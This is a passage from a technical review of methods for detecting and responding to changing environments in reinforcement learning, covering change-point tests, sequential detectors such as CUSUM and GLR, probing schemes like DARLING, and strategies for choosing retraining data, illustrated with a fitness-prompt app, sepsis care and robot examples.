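Off-policy evaluation faces the same problem. Bian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Off-policy Evaluation in Doubly Inhomogeneous Environments*, were partly motivated by intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, which span more than ten years and include patients who respond very differently to treatment. Their paper, due to appear in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2025, models the reward of subject i at time t as

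reward = θᵢ + λₜ + r(state, action) + noise

where θᵢ is a fixed amount for each person and λₜ a fixed amount for each date. A naturally active user has a high θ, and a holiday week may have a low λ. The next state follows a similar rule. Some of the time it depends on the person, some of the time on the date, and otherwise on the current state and action.

To estimate a policy's average reward at a given date, the method first fits this equation to the rewards. It then works backwards to the start of the record, using the Bellman equation and fitting new person and date effects at each step. Analysts can use the result to compute the overall average, the average for one person, the average for one date, and the value for one person on one date. With 100 users and 22 weeks, and ignoring constants, the error for a single week is about five times that of the overall average, and the error for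 a single person is about ten times that of the overall average.

The basic model has a serious limitation for detecting stale policies because its person and date effects do not depend on the action, so they shift the outcomes of all actions equally. The model can represent a winter that cuts everyone's daily steps by 500, but not users who tire of prompts, because fatigue would change the difference between sending a prompt and not sending one. Bian and colleagues describe an extension that allows for fatigue by letting the person and date effects depend on the action. They also describe an extension in which person and date effects multiply each other, so that a holiday can affect some people more than others, and they provide a procedure for choosing between this model and the basic one.

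Even the extended model estimates values only for the dates in the record. It could show that a policy of prompting everyone lost value in week 17, but it could not predict the policy's value in week 30.

### What the different tests miss

The table applies three kinds of tests to examples from earlier sections. It assumes unlimited data and correct models, so it shows what each test could detect at best.

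| Change | States and rewards, ignoring actions | Transitions and rewards | Optimal Q-function | New policy needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app sends prompts more often | Detects | No change | No change | No |
| More active users join, and the state records activity | Detects | No change | No change | No |
| The clinic replaces one waiting room with another | Detects | Detects | No change | No |
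| The step counter doubles every count | Detects | Detects | Detects | No |
| Two treatments, chosen by coin toss, swap rewards | Misses | Detects | Detects | Yes |
| Users tire of prompts | Detects | Detects | Detects | Yes |

A test of the transitions and rewards detects every change that the Q-function test can, plus some that don't alter the optimal Q-function. Some of these extra detections are useful. For example, the clinic's move from ward A to ward B can harm a policy trained mostly on ward A, but a Q-function test would not detect it.

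Other reported changes don't alter which policy is best. Hu and colleagues simulated two sets of dynamics that differ in strength but share the same best policy. Their method estimated the length of the window over which the dynamics were constant to within about 6 per cent for abrupt changes and 9 per cent for gradual ones. But the policy that earned the most was trained on all the records, ignoring every change, because it used more data. The policies that responded to the changes did about as well as one another and only slightly worse than the pooled one, so the unnecessary reports did little harm in this case.

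With limited data, the Q-function test can miss changes that a direct test detects, because Q-values add up estimated rewards over many future weeks and accumulate their errors. Suppose users in the prompt example tire permanently, and γ is 0.9. Comparing weekly steps directly gives a difference of about 3.5 standard errors. The optimal Q-value of sending falls by 3,200, but its standard error is about 1,300, and the Q-function test gives at most about 2.5 standard errors for any choice of date. With a threshold of three standard errors, only the direct test detects the change.

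This advantage disappears if the model is wrong. In simulations, Hu and colleagues used a model with a linear mean and a variance that does not depend on the state or action. Such a model could fail to detect a change that makes patients' blood pressure swing more widely around the same average, although the swings may kill them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Q-function estimates can also be unreliable, since a few poorly covered states and actions can distort the estimates for others.

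Li and colleagues compared their Q-function test with ODCP and with MBCD (model-based context detection), a method by Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva that estimates transitions and rewards with neural networks and applies a likelihood-ratio test. In simulations with 200 subjects, where policies were updated every 15 time points, the Q-function test generally led to higher rewards than MBCD, and in most cases than ODCP. They attribute the advantage over MBCD to errors in MBCD's models, though the state had only one variable, which should have made modelling easy. Every simulated change reversed the effect of the action, so the comparison could not show how often each test reports changes that do not matter or misses ones that do.

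The 2025 survey lists only four methods for testing stationarity. The Q-function test and ODCP are model-free, while MBCD and the doubly robust test by Wang and colleagues are model-based. The survey concludes that such tests find change points accurately and improve the policies learned afterwards. This overstates ODCP's accuracy, because ODCP can mistake a new behaviour policy for a new environment. The comparison that Li and colleagues published in 2025 omits the doubly robust test, the only model-based method of the four designed for states with many variables.

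## Detecting change while a policy is in use

The tests described so far examine a finished record, but a policy in use adds to its record every week. The policy's owners want an alarm soon after a change and few false alarms. Repeating an ordinary test each week produces too many false alarms. If the weekly tests are independent and each has a type-I error of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93 per cent. Statisticians have developed separate methods, called sequential or quickest change detection, for data that arrive one observation at a time.

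### Page's CUSUM

E. S. Page, a British statistician, published the best-known rule in 1954. It needs two distributions, p₀ for observations before the change and p₁ for observations after it. Each new observation x updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log[ p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ) ])

The logarithm is positive when the observation is more likely after a change than before one. The rule raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

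Suppose the prompt app keeps assigning prompts by coin toss, and each week an analyst computes the difference in daily steps between users with and without a prompt. The difference averages 300 before the change and −200 after it. In the earlier example, comparing 16 weeks with 6 gave a standard error of 200, which implies a standard error of about 418 for a single week. A typical week before the change then adds −0.72 to the total, and a typical week after it adds +0.72. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the total from becoming negative during good weeks. Without it, the total would be −11.4 after 16 typical good weeks, and it would take 16 typical bad weeks to return to zero.

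Raising the threshold h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. If nothing changes, the average time to a false alarm is at least eʰ weeks, whereas the delay in detecting a change grows only in proportion to h. The table ignores chance variation in the weekly differences.

| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm, at least | Alarm after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 10 weeks | 4th week |
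| 4.6 | 100 weeks | 7th week |
| 6.9 | 1,000 weeks | 10th week |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by about three more weeks. If the app prompts everyone during those weeks, each user loses 1,400 steps per week. With four times as many users, each week after the change would add 2.9 instead of 0.72 to the detection statistic, and the middle threshold would trigger an alarm in the second week.

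### When the size of the change is unknown

Page's rule assumes that the analyst knows what the data will look like after the change, but analysts rarely do. The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test estimates this instead. It reruns the likelihood-ratio test for stored data after each new observation, using all n observations since the last alarm. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version whose threshold grows slowly with n to account for the reruns. Unlike Page's rule, the test guarantees that the probability of any false alarm over a planned horizon of T steps stays below a chosen limit δ. The detection delay, which the paper calls latency, is the time within which an alarm follows a change with a chosen high probability. A good detector's delay grows only logarithmically with T and 1/δ.

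The delay depends far more on the size of the change. With a threshold of log(n^1.5/δ) and δ = 0.0045, the test needs about 30 observations on each side of the change if an action's success rate falls from 80 to 20 per cent. If the rate falls from 60 to 40 per cent, a third of the earlier drop, the test needs about 380 on each side. A change soon after the last alarm is therefore hard to detect however long the owners wait, because the history before the change is too short.

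### Watching the rewards

Rewards are the easiest signal to monitor because a policy's owners usually already record them. But in many tasks, rewards vary so much between attempts that a drop is hard to see. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) addresses this problem for tasks divided into episodes, which are separate attempts with a beginning and an end. Rewards within an episode depend on one another, and their average and spread differ from step to step, so standard tests fail to use some of the information they contain.

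Suppose an episode has two independent rewards with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the mean of each falls by 1. Their sum falls by 2 but has a standard deviation of about 10, so the drop is only 0.2 standard deviations. Weighting each reward by the inverse of its variance raises the drop to about 1.0 standard deviations, so a test needs about 1/25 as many episodes for the same power. For correlated rewards, the weights come from the inverse of the full covariance matrix. In control tasks with altered environments, Greenberg and Mannor found their test more powerful than standard ones, often by orders of magnitude. They also devised a bootstrap that resamples whole episodes to control false alarms when the test runs continuously. The method needs no model of the environment and does not change the policy.

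*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measured the trade-off between delay and false alarms on a reward signal. Two simulated agents trained for 40,000 episodes on a task in which one described a target and the other moved to it. At episode 20,000, the researchers changed either the reward function or the colours of the landmarks. They compared three detectors, all of which test whether recent values are distributed differently from slightly older ones. One used each episode's total reward, another smoothed it over eight episodes, and the third, PPR, also converted the smoothed values into a measure of how abruptly they were changing. The table gives averages over three runs.

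| Detector | Delay, reward change | Alarms before it | Delay, colour change | Alarms before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw totals | 18,424 episodes (one run of three) | 0 | 4,178 episodes (one run of three) | 0.3 |
| Smoothed totals | 104 episodes | 298 | 52 episodes | 300 |
| PPR | 251 episodes | 11 | 262 episodes | 8 |

The researchers describe the smoothed detector as faster but unstable, though its apparent speed may be due to chance. A detector that raises 300 alarms in 20,000 episodes averages one every 67 episodes, so an alarm within 52 or 104 episodes of the change is about what we would expect if nothing had changed. PPR averaged one alarm in roughly 2,000 episodes before the change, so its delay of about 250 episodes is better evidence of detection. Some early alarms may not have been false, because the agents were still learning, which shifted their rewards.

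The colour change barely affected the average reward, although the agents had to relearn how to communicate. Reward can also fall when no new policy is needed, such as during a winter in which everyone walks less. Reward monitoring is therefore useful as a general warning but poor evidence of what has changed.

### Watching predictions, novel states and transitions

Monitoring a learned model of the environment can give a more specific warning. In *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva describe MBCD, the model-based method compared earlier with the Q-function test. MBCD uses a version of Page's rule. It keeps one set of neural networks for each environment it has encountered, and each set predicts the next state and reward. After every step, it updates a running total of how much better another set fits the latest data than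 the current set does. When that total crosses a threshold, MBCD switches to the better-fitting set and its policy, or starts a new set if none fits.

Later detectors often dropped the running total and judged each step separately. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) review this work in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. PEDM, the best performer before their own method, trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and scores each transition by its prediction error. An earlier approach treated a state as unfamiliar if the agent was uncertain about its own actions there, since such uncertainty tends to be higher where training data are scarce.

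Nasvytis and colleagues object that researchers mostly tested these detectors on independent random noise or on lasting changes such as stronger gravity. A smudge on a robot's camera produces errors that persist from one reading to the next, and each reading may look plausible by itself. The leading detectors failed on such noise in their experiments. Their own method, DEXTER, computes statistics over a stretch of readings, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values, and scores the stretch with random decision trees that separate unusual cases from normal ones. DEXTER detected the disturbances reliably, and adding up its scores with a CUSUM rule significantly reduced the number of steps before an alarm.

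In *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, Lee and Shim (2025) monitor transitions without modelling them. They write each episode as a string of symbols, one for each state, and count the edits that turn a recent string into an older one. Going from ABBC to ABC takes one deletion, for example. If the environment sends the agent along different paths, the edit counts grow. Their measures separated changed from unchanged environments at several levels of noise, without using rewards. On stored data, a change in the strings can also come from a change in the behaviour policy. A fixed policy rules this out, but a new mix of starting states can still change the strings.

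These signals fail in different ways in the prompt example. Novelty detection would miss users' fatigue, since a user who walks 5,800 steps instead of 6,300 is in a familiar state. It would raise an alarm if many active users joined, even though prompts still affected each group as before. A prediction model would detect the shortfall of 500 steps, but because the app now prompts everyone, its errors would not distinguish fatigue from the effect of winter.

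### Changes that the policy in use cannot reveal

That last failure can happen with any detector, because a policy produces data only about the actions it takes, so monitoring cannot show when the effects of other actions change. Suppose the app's owners detect the fatigue, retrain, and stop sending prompts. Half a year later, users have recovered and a prompt would again add 300 steps a day. Daily step counts stay at 6,000, every prediction remains accurate and no state is new, yet each user takes 2,100 fewer steps a week than they would with prompts.

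In *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) study an extreme case they call dormant dynamics drift. A robot's joint motor loses strength, but the current task hardly uses that joint. Every sequence of states and actions under the current policy is exactly as probable as before, so passive observation cannot detect the change, however long it continues. Unlike the change in the recovered app users, the weak joint does no harm for now, but it matters when the robot gets its next task, which is not known in advance.

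Their method uses the waiting time to test the joints deliberately:

1. Choose a short test movement that exercises one joint, favouring the test that promises the largest reduction in expected future loss for its cost.
2. Subtract the response predicted for a healthy robot, and measure how closely the remainder matches the predicted response to a fault in that joint.
3. Update the probability that each joint is at fault, and repeat.
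4. Estimate how much strength the faulty joint has left, using only measurements that favour a fault over no fault.
5. Strengthen the commands to that joint accordingly. A joint known to work at half strength, for instance, gets commands twice as large.
6. For each possible next task, compute a cautious lower limit on performance. Use the corrected policy if the limit is high enough, and a safe fallback otherwise.

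Across simulated robots with two additional test movements for recovery, the method detected 76 per cent of the faults, compared with 60 per cent for the best alternative and 34 per cent for randomly chosen tests. On a simulated cheetah, it detected 75 per cent of faults and no alternative exceeded 34 per cent, but on a humanoid it detected only 17 per cent, fewer than several alternatives. With two test movements before the next task arrived, detection fell to 20 per cent. When a fault left a joint with 70 per cent of its strength, the response was too close to the noise for the method to beat the best alternative.

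The setting is also favourable, since at most one joint fails, the researchers have a model of each fault and calibration data, and the robot can make test movements without risk. Even so, the robot's performance fell below the supposedly safe lower limit in 15 per cent of cases.

Some problems allow change to be detected without deliberate tests. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) considers a controller that tries to hold a system's output steady, with no penalty on the size of its control inputs. A perfect controller leaves only unavoidable noise in the output, so any excess over that level is evidence of a change. The method detects only changes that produce such an excess. The prompt app has no such reference level, because 6,000 steps may or may not be the most its users could achieve.

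### Probing with random actions

The general remedy is probing, in which the policy occasionally takes actions to gather information. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues develop it for bandits, which are decision problems with no changing state. Their framework combines a standard learning algorithm, a change detector and a schedule of forced actions, and restarts the learning algorithm whenever the detector signals a change.

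Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, extend the idea to reinforcement learning with finitely many states and episodes of fixed length. The method works as a wrapper around any learning algorithm designed for a constant environment:

1. Set aside one episode in every 1/α for probing, where α is the probing rate. At each step of such an episode, choose the action at random, with equal probabilities.
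2. After each probing step, add the reward to a history for that combination of state, action and step number.
3. For the same combination, keep one history for each possible next state, and add a 1 to the history of the state that occurred and a 0 to the others.
4. Run the GLR test, or a similar one, on every updated history. One set of tests looks for changes in rewards and the other for changes in transitions.
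5. At an alarm, erase the learner's knowledge and all histories, and start again.

The learner does not use data from the probing episodes, because its guarantees usually assume that it chose the actions that produced its data. Erasing everything after an alarm is crude, and partial restarts are one alternative.

The number of histories to test grows quickly with the number of states, actions and steps. With 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps per episode, DARLING tests 400 reward histories and 4,000 transition histories. To account for this, its theory requires a false-alarm limit below 1/T for each history, where T is the number of episodes. The experiments use a looser limit of 1/√T, or 0.0045 for 50,000 episodes. Across 4,400 histories these limits add up to about 20, so they give no guarantee about the overall false-alarm probability, although such tests usually raise far fewer false alarms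 than their limits allow.

### What dynamic-regret bounds promise

Researchers compare methods of this kind by their dynamic regret. DARLING's authors prove a lower bound for an environment with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and N abrupt changes over T episodes. Ignoring constants, every algorithm must lose at least

√(S·A·H³·N·T)

in some such environment. The argument hides a slightly better choice and moves it after every change:

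1. Divide the T episodes into about N segments of length L = T/N. In each one, a single combination of state, action and step raises the chance of ending in a rewarding state by ε. That state then pays for about H steps.
2. There are about S·A·H combinations to try, and distinguishing an advantage of ε from chance takes about 1/ε² tries of each.
3. Set ε = √(SAH/L), so that the search takes up the whole segment.
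4. The learner misses the best choice in most episodes and loses about εH in each, which comes to H√(SAH·L) per segment.
5. Multiplying by N and substituting T/N for L gives the bound.

Under its assumptions, DARLING matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. Because of the square root, the loss per episode shrinks as T grows if the number of changes stays fixed. If an environment drifts at a constant rate forever, the best achievable regret grows in proportion to T, so no method can bring the loss per episode down to zero.

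In the environment with 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps per episode, the formula bounds the lost reward at 200,000 for 5 changes in 50,000 episodes. With rewards between 0 and 1, the most a policy could earn is one million. Four times as many changes double the bound, and 659 changes raise it to 2.3 million, which is more than the total reward available. The bound is therefore useful only when changes are fairly rare.

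### Why MASTER's detector does not trigger

MASTER, which Wei and Luo introduced in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021), is the main earlier method that also needs no advance knowledge of the changes. It runs copies of a learner over different lengths of time and launches new copies at random, so that some keep exploring afresh. It checks whether the results are consistent with the learner's guarantees for a nearly constant environment, rather than testing rewards and transitions directly. It restarts if a copy earns much more than the learners' optimistic estimates, or if rewards fall far short of them.

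The margins that define "much more" and "far short" turn out to be enormous. For rewards between 0 and 1, the first check compares a difference that can never exceed 1 with a threshold of at least

54 · (log₂T + 1) · log T / √T

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) calculate in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that MASTER's checks for change can work only if the horizon is at least 1.24 billion steps, or 143 billion in the simplest bandit with two actions. Over shorter horizons, MASTER restarts only on its fixed schedule and behaves much like a method that restarts at random. Its regret bound exceeds the total available reward for horizons up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps. In their bandit simulations, methods based on quickest change detection consistently did better than MASTER.

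For the episodic problems that DARLING addresses, the required horizon is at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes. At one episode per second, that would take about 460 billion years.

The DARLING paper also disputes MASTER's proof. One step of the proof assigns a fixed probability to the launch of a new copy at a given time, provided the current block of time has not ended. Gerogiannis and colleagues argue that this is wrong because alarms from the copies can end the block, so its length depends on the launches. They doubt the proof is easy to repair. The later bandit paper repeats the claim, but it is not an independent check because the two papers share authors. Wei and Luo appear not to have replied in print.

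The objection as stated may have an answer, because whether a block is still running at a given time depends only on earlier events, and the random draw that determines whether a new copy launches at that time is independent of the past. But the proof also conditions on the learner's estimate at that time, which can depend on whether a new copy has just started, so this step needs a more careful argument. Even if the proof were sound, the thresholds would still be out of reach in practice.

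### The price of probing

DARLING's own guarantee depends on two assumptions. Reachability means that random actions lead to every state, at every step, with at least some probability p. Separation means that the interval between changes is long enough for the probes to gather the observations they need before and after each change. To collect n observations of one state-action pair, the method needs about

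A × n / (p × α) episodes

Suppose the detector needs 50 observations of one action in a particular state, where 2 actions are available. Suppose also that 5 per cent of episodes are probes, which choose actions at random, and that 10 per cent of probes reach the state. Half of those take the action, so the detector gets one observation every 400 episodes on average and needs about 20,000 episodes in total. A clinic that counted each patient as an episode and treated 20 a day would wait almost three years, and would choose treatments at random for about 1,000 patients in that time.

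More probing shortens the wait but loses more reward while nothing is changing. Suppose a probing episode loses as much as an episode under a stale policy, and changes come every 100,000 episodes. Probing 5 per cent of the time then loses the equivalent of 5,000 such episodes to probes and 20,000 to delay. At 20 per cent, probes account for 20,000 and delay for 5,000. At 10 per cent each accounts for 10,000, which gives the lowest total. The best probing rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the time between changes. DARLING similarly probes more often after each restart. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (Li and Hsieh, 2026) uses exploration that diminishes over time, in a setting where each option's state evolves. In simulations, its regret came close to that of a learner told when to restart.

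Structure in the problem can also reduce the number of probes needed. If an app shows 5 articles at a time and records clicks on each, 20 probes are enough to observe 100 articles once. If rewards depend linearly on d features, probing d well-chosen actions is enough to reveal any change in the rewards. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues found that an algorithm can detect a change sooner if it learns which actions to probe than if it tries them in turn. In DARLING's version for linear problems, however, the learner must run many random episodes after every restart to find which informative actions it can reach. With 10 features, 2 actions and 20 steps, the formula for a run of 50,000 episodes gives about 15,800 random episodes.

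The tests of DARLING covered ten simulated benchmarks, five with small sets of states and five with linear structure, over 50,000 episodes each. When the environment changed abruptly, on average about every 76, 660 or 5,700 episodes, DARLING earned the highest total reward at all three rates, ahead of methods that were given in advance the amount the environment would change. It also did well under gradual drift. It was fast, taking 0.83 milliseconds per episode on the small problems.

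The paper credits direct detection for DARLING's advantage over MASTER, but that is hard to accept for every setting. With a change every 76 episodes, even a 5 per cent probing rate gives only about four probes between changes. The authors say they used the rate in the theorem, which is much lower. For 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, it gives one probe in about 2,600 episodes, or 20 in the whole run. The GLR test with the stated threshold needs at least 14 observations in one history to raise an alarm, even if a reward goes from always 0 to always 1, but each action would average at most 10. In a small environment like this, DARLING's detector would almost never trigger either, so some of its lead probably comes from the learning algorithm inside the wrapper. The authors acknowledge that almost all of their experiments violate the reachability and separation assumptions.

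*The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) examines how failed detection affects restart methods. Besides delays, it accounts for losses from missed changes and from the confusion they cause later, as when data from two environments end up in the same history.

### Where random actions are acceptable

A probing schedule exposes people or equipment to actions that the policy rates as worse, so whether it is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad action can do. In the app, an unwanted prompt is a minor annoyance, and a missing one means a few hundred fewer steps. Suppose the app's owners prompt 95 per cent of users and keep using a coin toss for the other 5 per cent. Only 2.5 per cent of users then go without a prompt in a given week, which lowers the average across all users by 7.5 steps a day while prompts still work.

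This small group makes detection slow. With the same number of users as before, the weekly estimate of a prompt's effect has about ten times the variance it had when a coin toss decided for everyone. Page's rule with a threshold of 4.6 would take about 66 weeks instead of seven to raise an alarm. The owners could compensate with about ten times as many users or with a larger random group. Enlarging the random group is acceptable because the actions are nearly harmless.

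Random treatment of patients in septic shock would be indefensible, especially under DARLING, which chooses randomly at every step of a probing episode and could give a patient a long series of poor decisions. A more acceptable design would randomize a single decision, and only where clinicians consider both options reasonable. It would collect no data on options that everyone believes to be harmful, so it would not detect a change that made one of them beneficial. Clinicians who override the policy's advice provide some data on other actions without randomization, but they usually have a reason, such as a patient who looks worse than the chart suggests. A difference in outcomes may reflect that reason and not a change in the environment.

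Machines fall somewhere in between. A robot can test an idle joint with little risk, but random signals at a busy intersection would cause the congestion the policy is meant to prevent. Tests could run at night, though they would show only how the intersection behaves in light traffic.

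## Choosing the data and the moment for retraining

An alarm means that something has probably changed. The policy's owners then have to choose which records to learn a new policy from, and whether to retrain now, later or not at all.

### What six weeks of data buy and cost

Keeping records from before a change biases an estimate towards conditions that no longer exist, but discarding them raises its variance because less data remains.

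In the prompt example, the estimated effect of a prompt has a standard error of about 418 steps with one week of data and about 418/√n steps with n weeks. The true effect since week 17 is −200 steps. Suppose the designers retrain at the end of week 22, and the new policy prompts everyone if the estimated effect is positive and no one if it is negative.

| Data used | Expected estimate | Standard error | Chance of the wrong policy |
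|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 weeks | +164 | 89 | 97% |
| Last 12 weeks | +50 | 121 | 66% |
| Last 7 weeks | −129 | 158 | 21% |
| Last 6 weeks | −200 | 171 | 12% |
| Last 3 weeks | −200 | 241 | 20% |

Adding one old week to the six correct weeks barely changes the typical size of the error (173 steps instead of 171). But it nearly doubles the chance of choosing the wrong policy, because the old week always pushes the estimate towards prompting.

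Discarding older data makes retraining more likely to choose the wrong policy when nothing has changed. If a prompt had added 100 steps in every week of the record, retraining on the last six weeks would lead to the wrong policy 28 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for all 22 weeks.

For a simple average like this one, pooling the old and new records gives a lower mean squared error than discarding the old ones if the true change is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. Otherwise, discarding them is better. Here the change is 500 steps and the standard error is 200. But the backward scan rejects only when the difference is about three standard errors, so a change of one to three standard errors can be large enough to harm the policy and still too small to detect. The strict threshold limits false reports of change, and an analyst who only wants a good policy could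 reasonably use a laxer one.

Analysts can also keep every record and give recent ones more weight. Li and colleagues adapted an existing kernel-based method to do this. Their version multiplies each squared error in fitted Q-iteration by a weight that falls with the record's age along a bell curve, whose width is called the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 2.2 weeks, the expected estimate in the prompt example is −195 and the chance of choosing the wrong policy is 17 per cent. With 8.8 weeks, the estimate is +51 and the chance is 68 per cent. Analysts who use weighting don't have to date the change, but the right bandwidth still depends on when it happened. Weighting makes most sense for gradual drift, where no stretch of the record is free of change.

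Older data can also become useful again. In the exam-period example, prompts helped in weeks 1 to 8 and again in weeks 15 to 22. The last eight weeks alone give a standard error of 148 steps, and adding the first eight, which the backward scan would discard, reduces it to 104. Li and colleagues suggest borrowing more from the past when the p-values form a U shape. In their study of medical interns, the whole record gave a better policy than the latest segment for one specialty, pediatrics.

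### How the choices compare in simulation

Li and colleagues compared several of these choices in the simulations that pitted their Q-function test against ODCP and MBCD. Each run began with stored data on 200 subjects over 100 time points and continued to time 300. New change points arrived at random, on average every 50 time points, so most runs had three or four. The procedure was a loop:

1. Find the latest change point in the stored data, and learn a policy from the records after it.
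2. Use this policy for the next 15 time points, with occasional random actions.
3. Test the records since the last detected change point, including the new batch, for a newer one.
4. Drop the records before any new change point, learn the policy again, and return to step 2.

All the methods used fitted Q-iteration with decision trees, so they differed only in the data they learned from. The table gives the results for the strongest treatment effect.

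| Method | Data used | Reward compared with the Q-function test |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record | Everything | Much lower |
| Random change point | Records after a random time in the latest batch | Lower in almost all cases |
| ODCP | Records after a detected change in states and rewards | Lower in most cases |
| MBCD | Records after a detected change in a learned model | Lower in general |
| Kernel weighting | Everything, weighted by age, with four bandwidths | Equal or lower in most cases |

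They also ran a benchmark that used the true change points, which an analyst would not know. Its lead over the Q-function test is the performance lost to imperfect detection, but their written summary of the findings doesn't discuss this gap.

Kernel weighting was the closest competitor, but its results depended heavily on the bandwidth, and Li and colleagues note that there is no clear way to choose one in practice. When they reduced the treatment effects to 0.5 and 0.3 of their original size, the differences between methods shrank, from tenths of a reward unit per time point at the strongest setting to hundredths at the weakest. Choosing the right segment matters most when the wrong action loses a lot of reward.

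Some features of the design favour the Q-function test. Every change reverses the action's effect on the reward or the next state, so records from consecutive periods cancel out, which is about the worst case for pooling. The random method learns from 15 time points at most, so its poor results reflect too little data as well as a wrong date. For MBCD, the researchers set an alarm threshold at which false alarms would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴³. This strict threshold delays real alarms, which may partly explain why MBCD performed worse.

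The simulated environment also alternates between two sets of conditions, so after the second change, the records from before the first change match the current conditions exactly. None of the methods selects those records, and even the benchmark discards them.

### Keeping what has not changed

A change may affect only part of the environment, but a single cut-off date treats all of it as changed. In *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes*, Maity, Modak and Toso (2026) instead choose two separate histories for each state and action, one to estimate the average reward and the other to estimate the probabilities of the next state.

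The method starts with data from the current period and adds earlier periods one at a time, the most recent first. At each step it computes the average and a confidence interval, and it stops when the intervals no longer all overlap. Suppose the current period gives an average reward of 0.50 ± 0.20. Adding the previous period gives 0.45 ± 0.14, and adding the one before that gives 0.15 ± 0.12. The first two intervals overlap between 0.31 and 0.59, but the third ends at 0.27, below that range. The method keeps two periods and uses the midpoint of the overlap, 0.45, as its estimate.

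In the prompt example, only the value of sending a prompt changed, while unprompted users walked 6,000 steps throughout. Using data from all 22 weeks for unprompted users and from the last six for prompted users reduces the standard error of a prompt's effect from 171 to 136, and the chance of choosing the wrong policy from 12 to 7 per cent.

Maity and colleagues prove that if at most a share ε of the entries changes between periods and each period has H observations, the average long-run loss of reward is at most of the order of √(ε/H), ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner needs to store only about 1/ε past periods, or 20 if 5 per cent of the entries change each time. The bound assumes that the number of states times ε is at most 2, that the learner knows ε and the dates on which changes may occur, and that every state and action keeps appearing in the data. Knowing the dates is realistic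 for a retailer that revises its prices every quarter, but not when the change comes from users tiring of messages.

Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, look for a milder alternative to the full restarts that methods such as DARLING use. Their baseline, RestartQ-UCB, learns online and erases everything on a fixed schedule. At each restart it sets every Q-value to the highest possible value, so that each action looks attractive until the algorithm has tried it again. They propose three changes:

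- A partial restart raises each learned Q-value only by the most that the optimal Q-value could have changed. In an episode of five steps with rewards of at most 1, a full restart sets every first-step value to 5. If the largest possible change is 0.7, an action worth 1.2 restarts at 1.9 and one worth 4 at 4.7, so the algorithm wastes little time on the poor action.
- An adaptive restart happens only when it should pay off. The algorithm records the reward of a stretch of episodes spent learning, the best stretch so far, and the latest stretch. Suppose these are 20, 100 and 80, with ten stretches left. Continuing would bring 800, while restarting would bring 20 + 9 × 100 = 920, so the algorithm restarts. With only three stretches left, continuing wins by 240 to 220.
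- A selective restart adjusts only the Q-values on the path that led to a surprising result, raising them if the result was better than before and lowering them if it was worse.

Tests of these ideas used an environment with random rewards and a simulated combination lock that rewards only a correct sequence of actions. Compared with the baseline, adaptive and partial restarts together lowered dynamic regret by 74 per cent in the random environment and by 45 per cent in the lock with abrupt changes. Selective restarts, combined with a faster learning algorithm, lowered it by 91 per cent in the same lock. The baseline's regret was high mainly because it often restarted when its policy was still good.

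Both environments are tiny, with five actions and five steps per episode, and the researchers ran each trial only five times. A partial restart requires a limit on how much the environment can change, and estimating this limit too high makes the restart nearly a full one. The adaptive rule relies on rewards, so it would not detect the recovery of app users who no longer receive prompts. The relative performance of selective restarts began to decline after several thousand episodes.

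### One policy for each past regime

If conditions recur, a designer can prepare a policy for each past set of conditions, or regime. In *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization*, Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2021) divide the stored data into regimes, learn a sub-policy from each, and switch between the sub-policies during deployment according to how well each is doing.

They offer two ways to divide the data. The first slides two adjacent windows along the record and compares their average rewards. It marks the date with the largest difference as a change point, excludes nearby dates, and repeats until no difference exceeds a threshold. They prove that this assigns few records to the wrong regime, but the guarantee requires a lot of data. With rewards between 0 and 1, a change of 0.2 in the average reward, 100,000 records and 95 per cent confidence, each window must contain about 3,300 records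 and each regime more than 13,000. Because the detector looks only at average rewards, it would also miss a change in which two treatments assigned by coin toss swapped rewards.

Hong and colleagues' other option is a hidden Markov model. It assumes that an unobserved regime determines how rewards depend on the situation and the action, and it estimates the most likely regime for each record. It can assign two separate periods to the same regime. They have no error bound for this method, but it did better in their experiments.

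In the exam example, the app would have one policy that sends prompts and one that does not. When the next exams began, it would only have to detect that the second was doing better, without relearning anything. The method provides no policy for a regime that never occurred in the records. It also assumes that actions do not influence the regime, so it can't account for fatigue caused by the prompts, and it applies only to bandit problems.

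### When retraining is worth its cost

A detector's threshold usually reflects how surprising the data are, whereas the decision to retrain should also depend on what a mistake would cost. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposes a rule for forecasting models that weighs two costs. Needless retraining wastes staff time and computing and risks introducing a worse model. Failing to retrain after a real change leaves a stale model in use. The rule is to retrain when

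probability of a shift > cost of needless retraining / cost of staying stale

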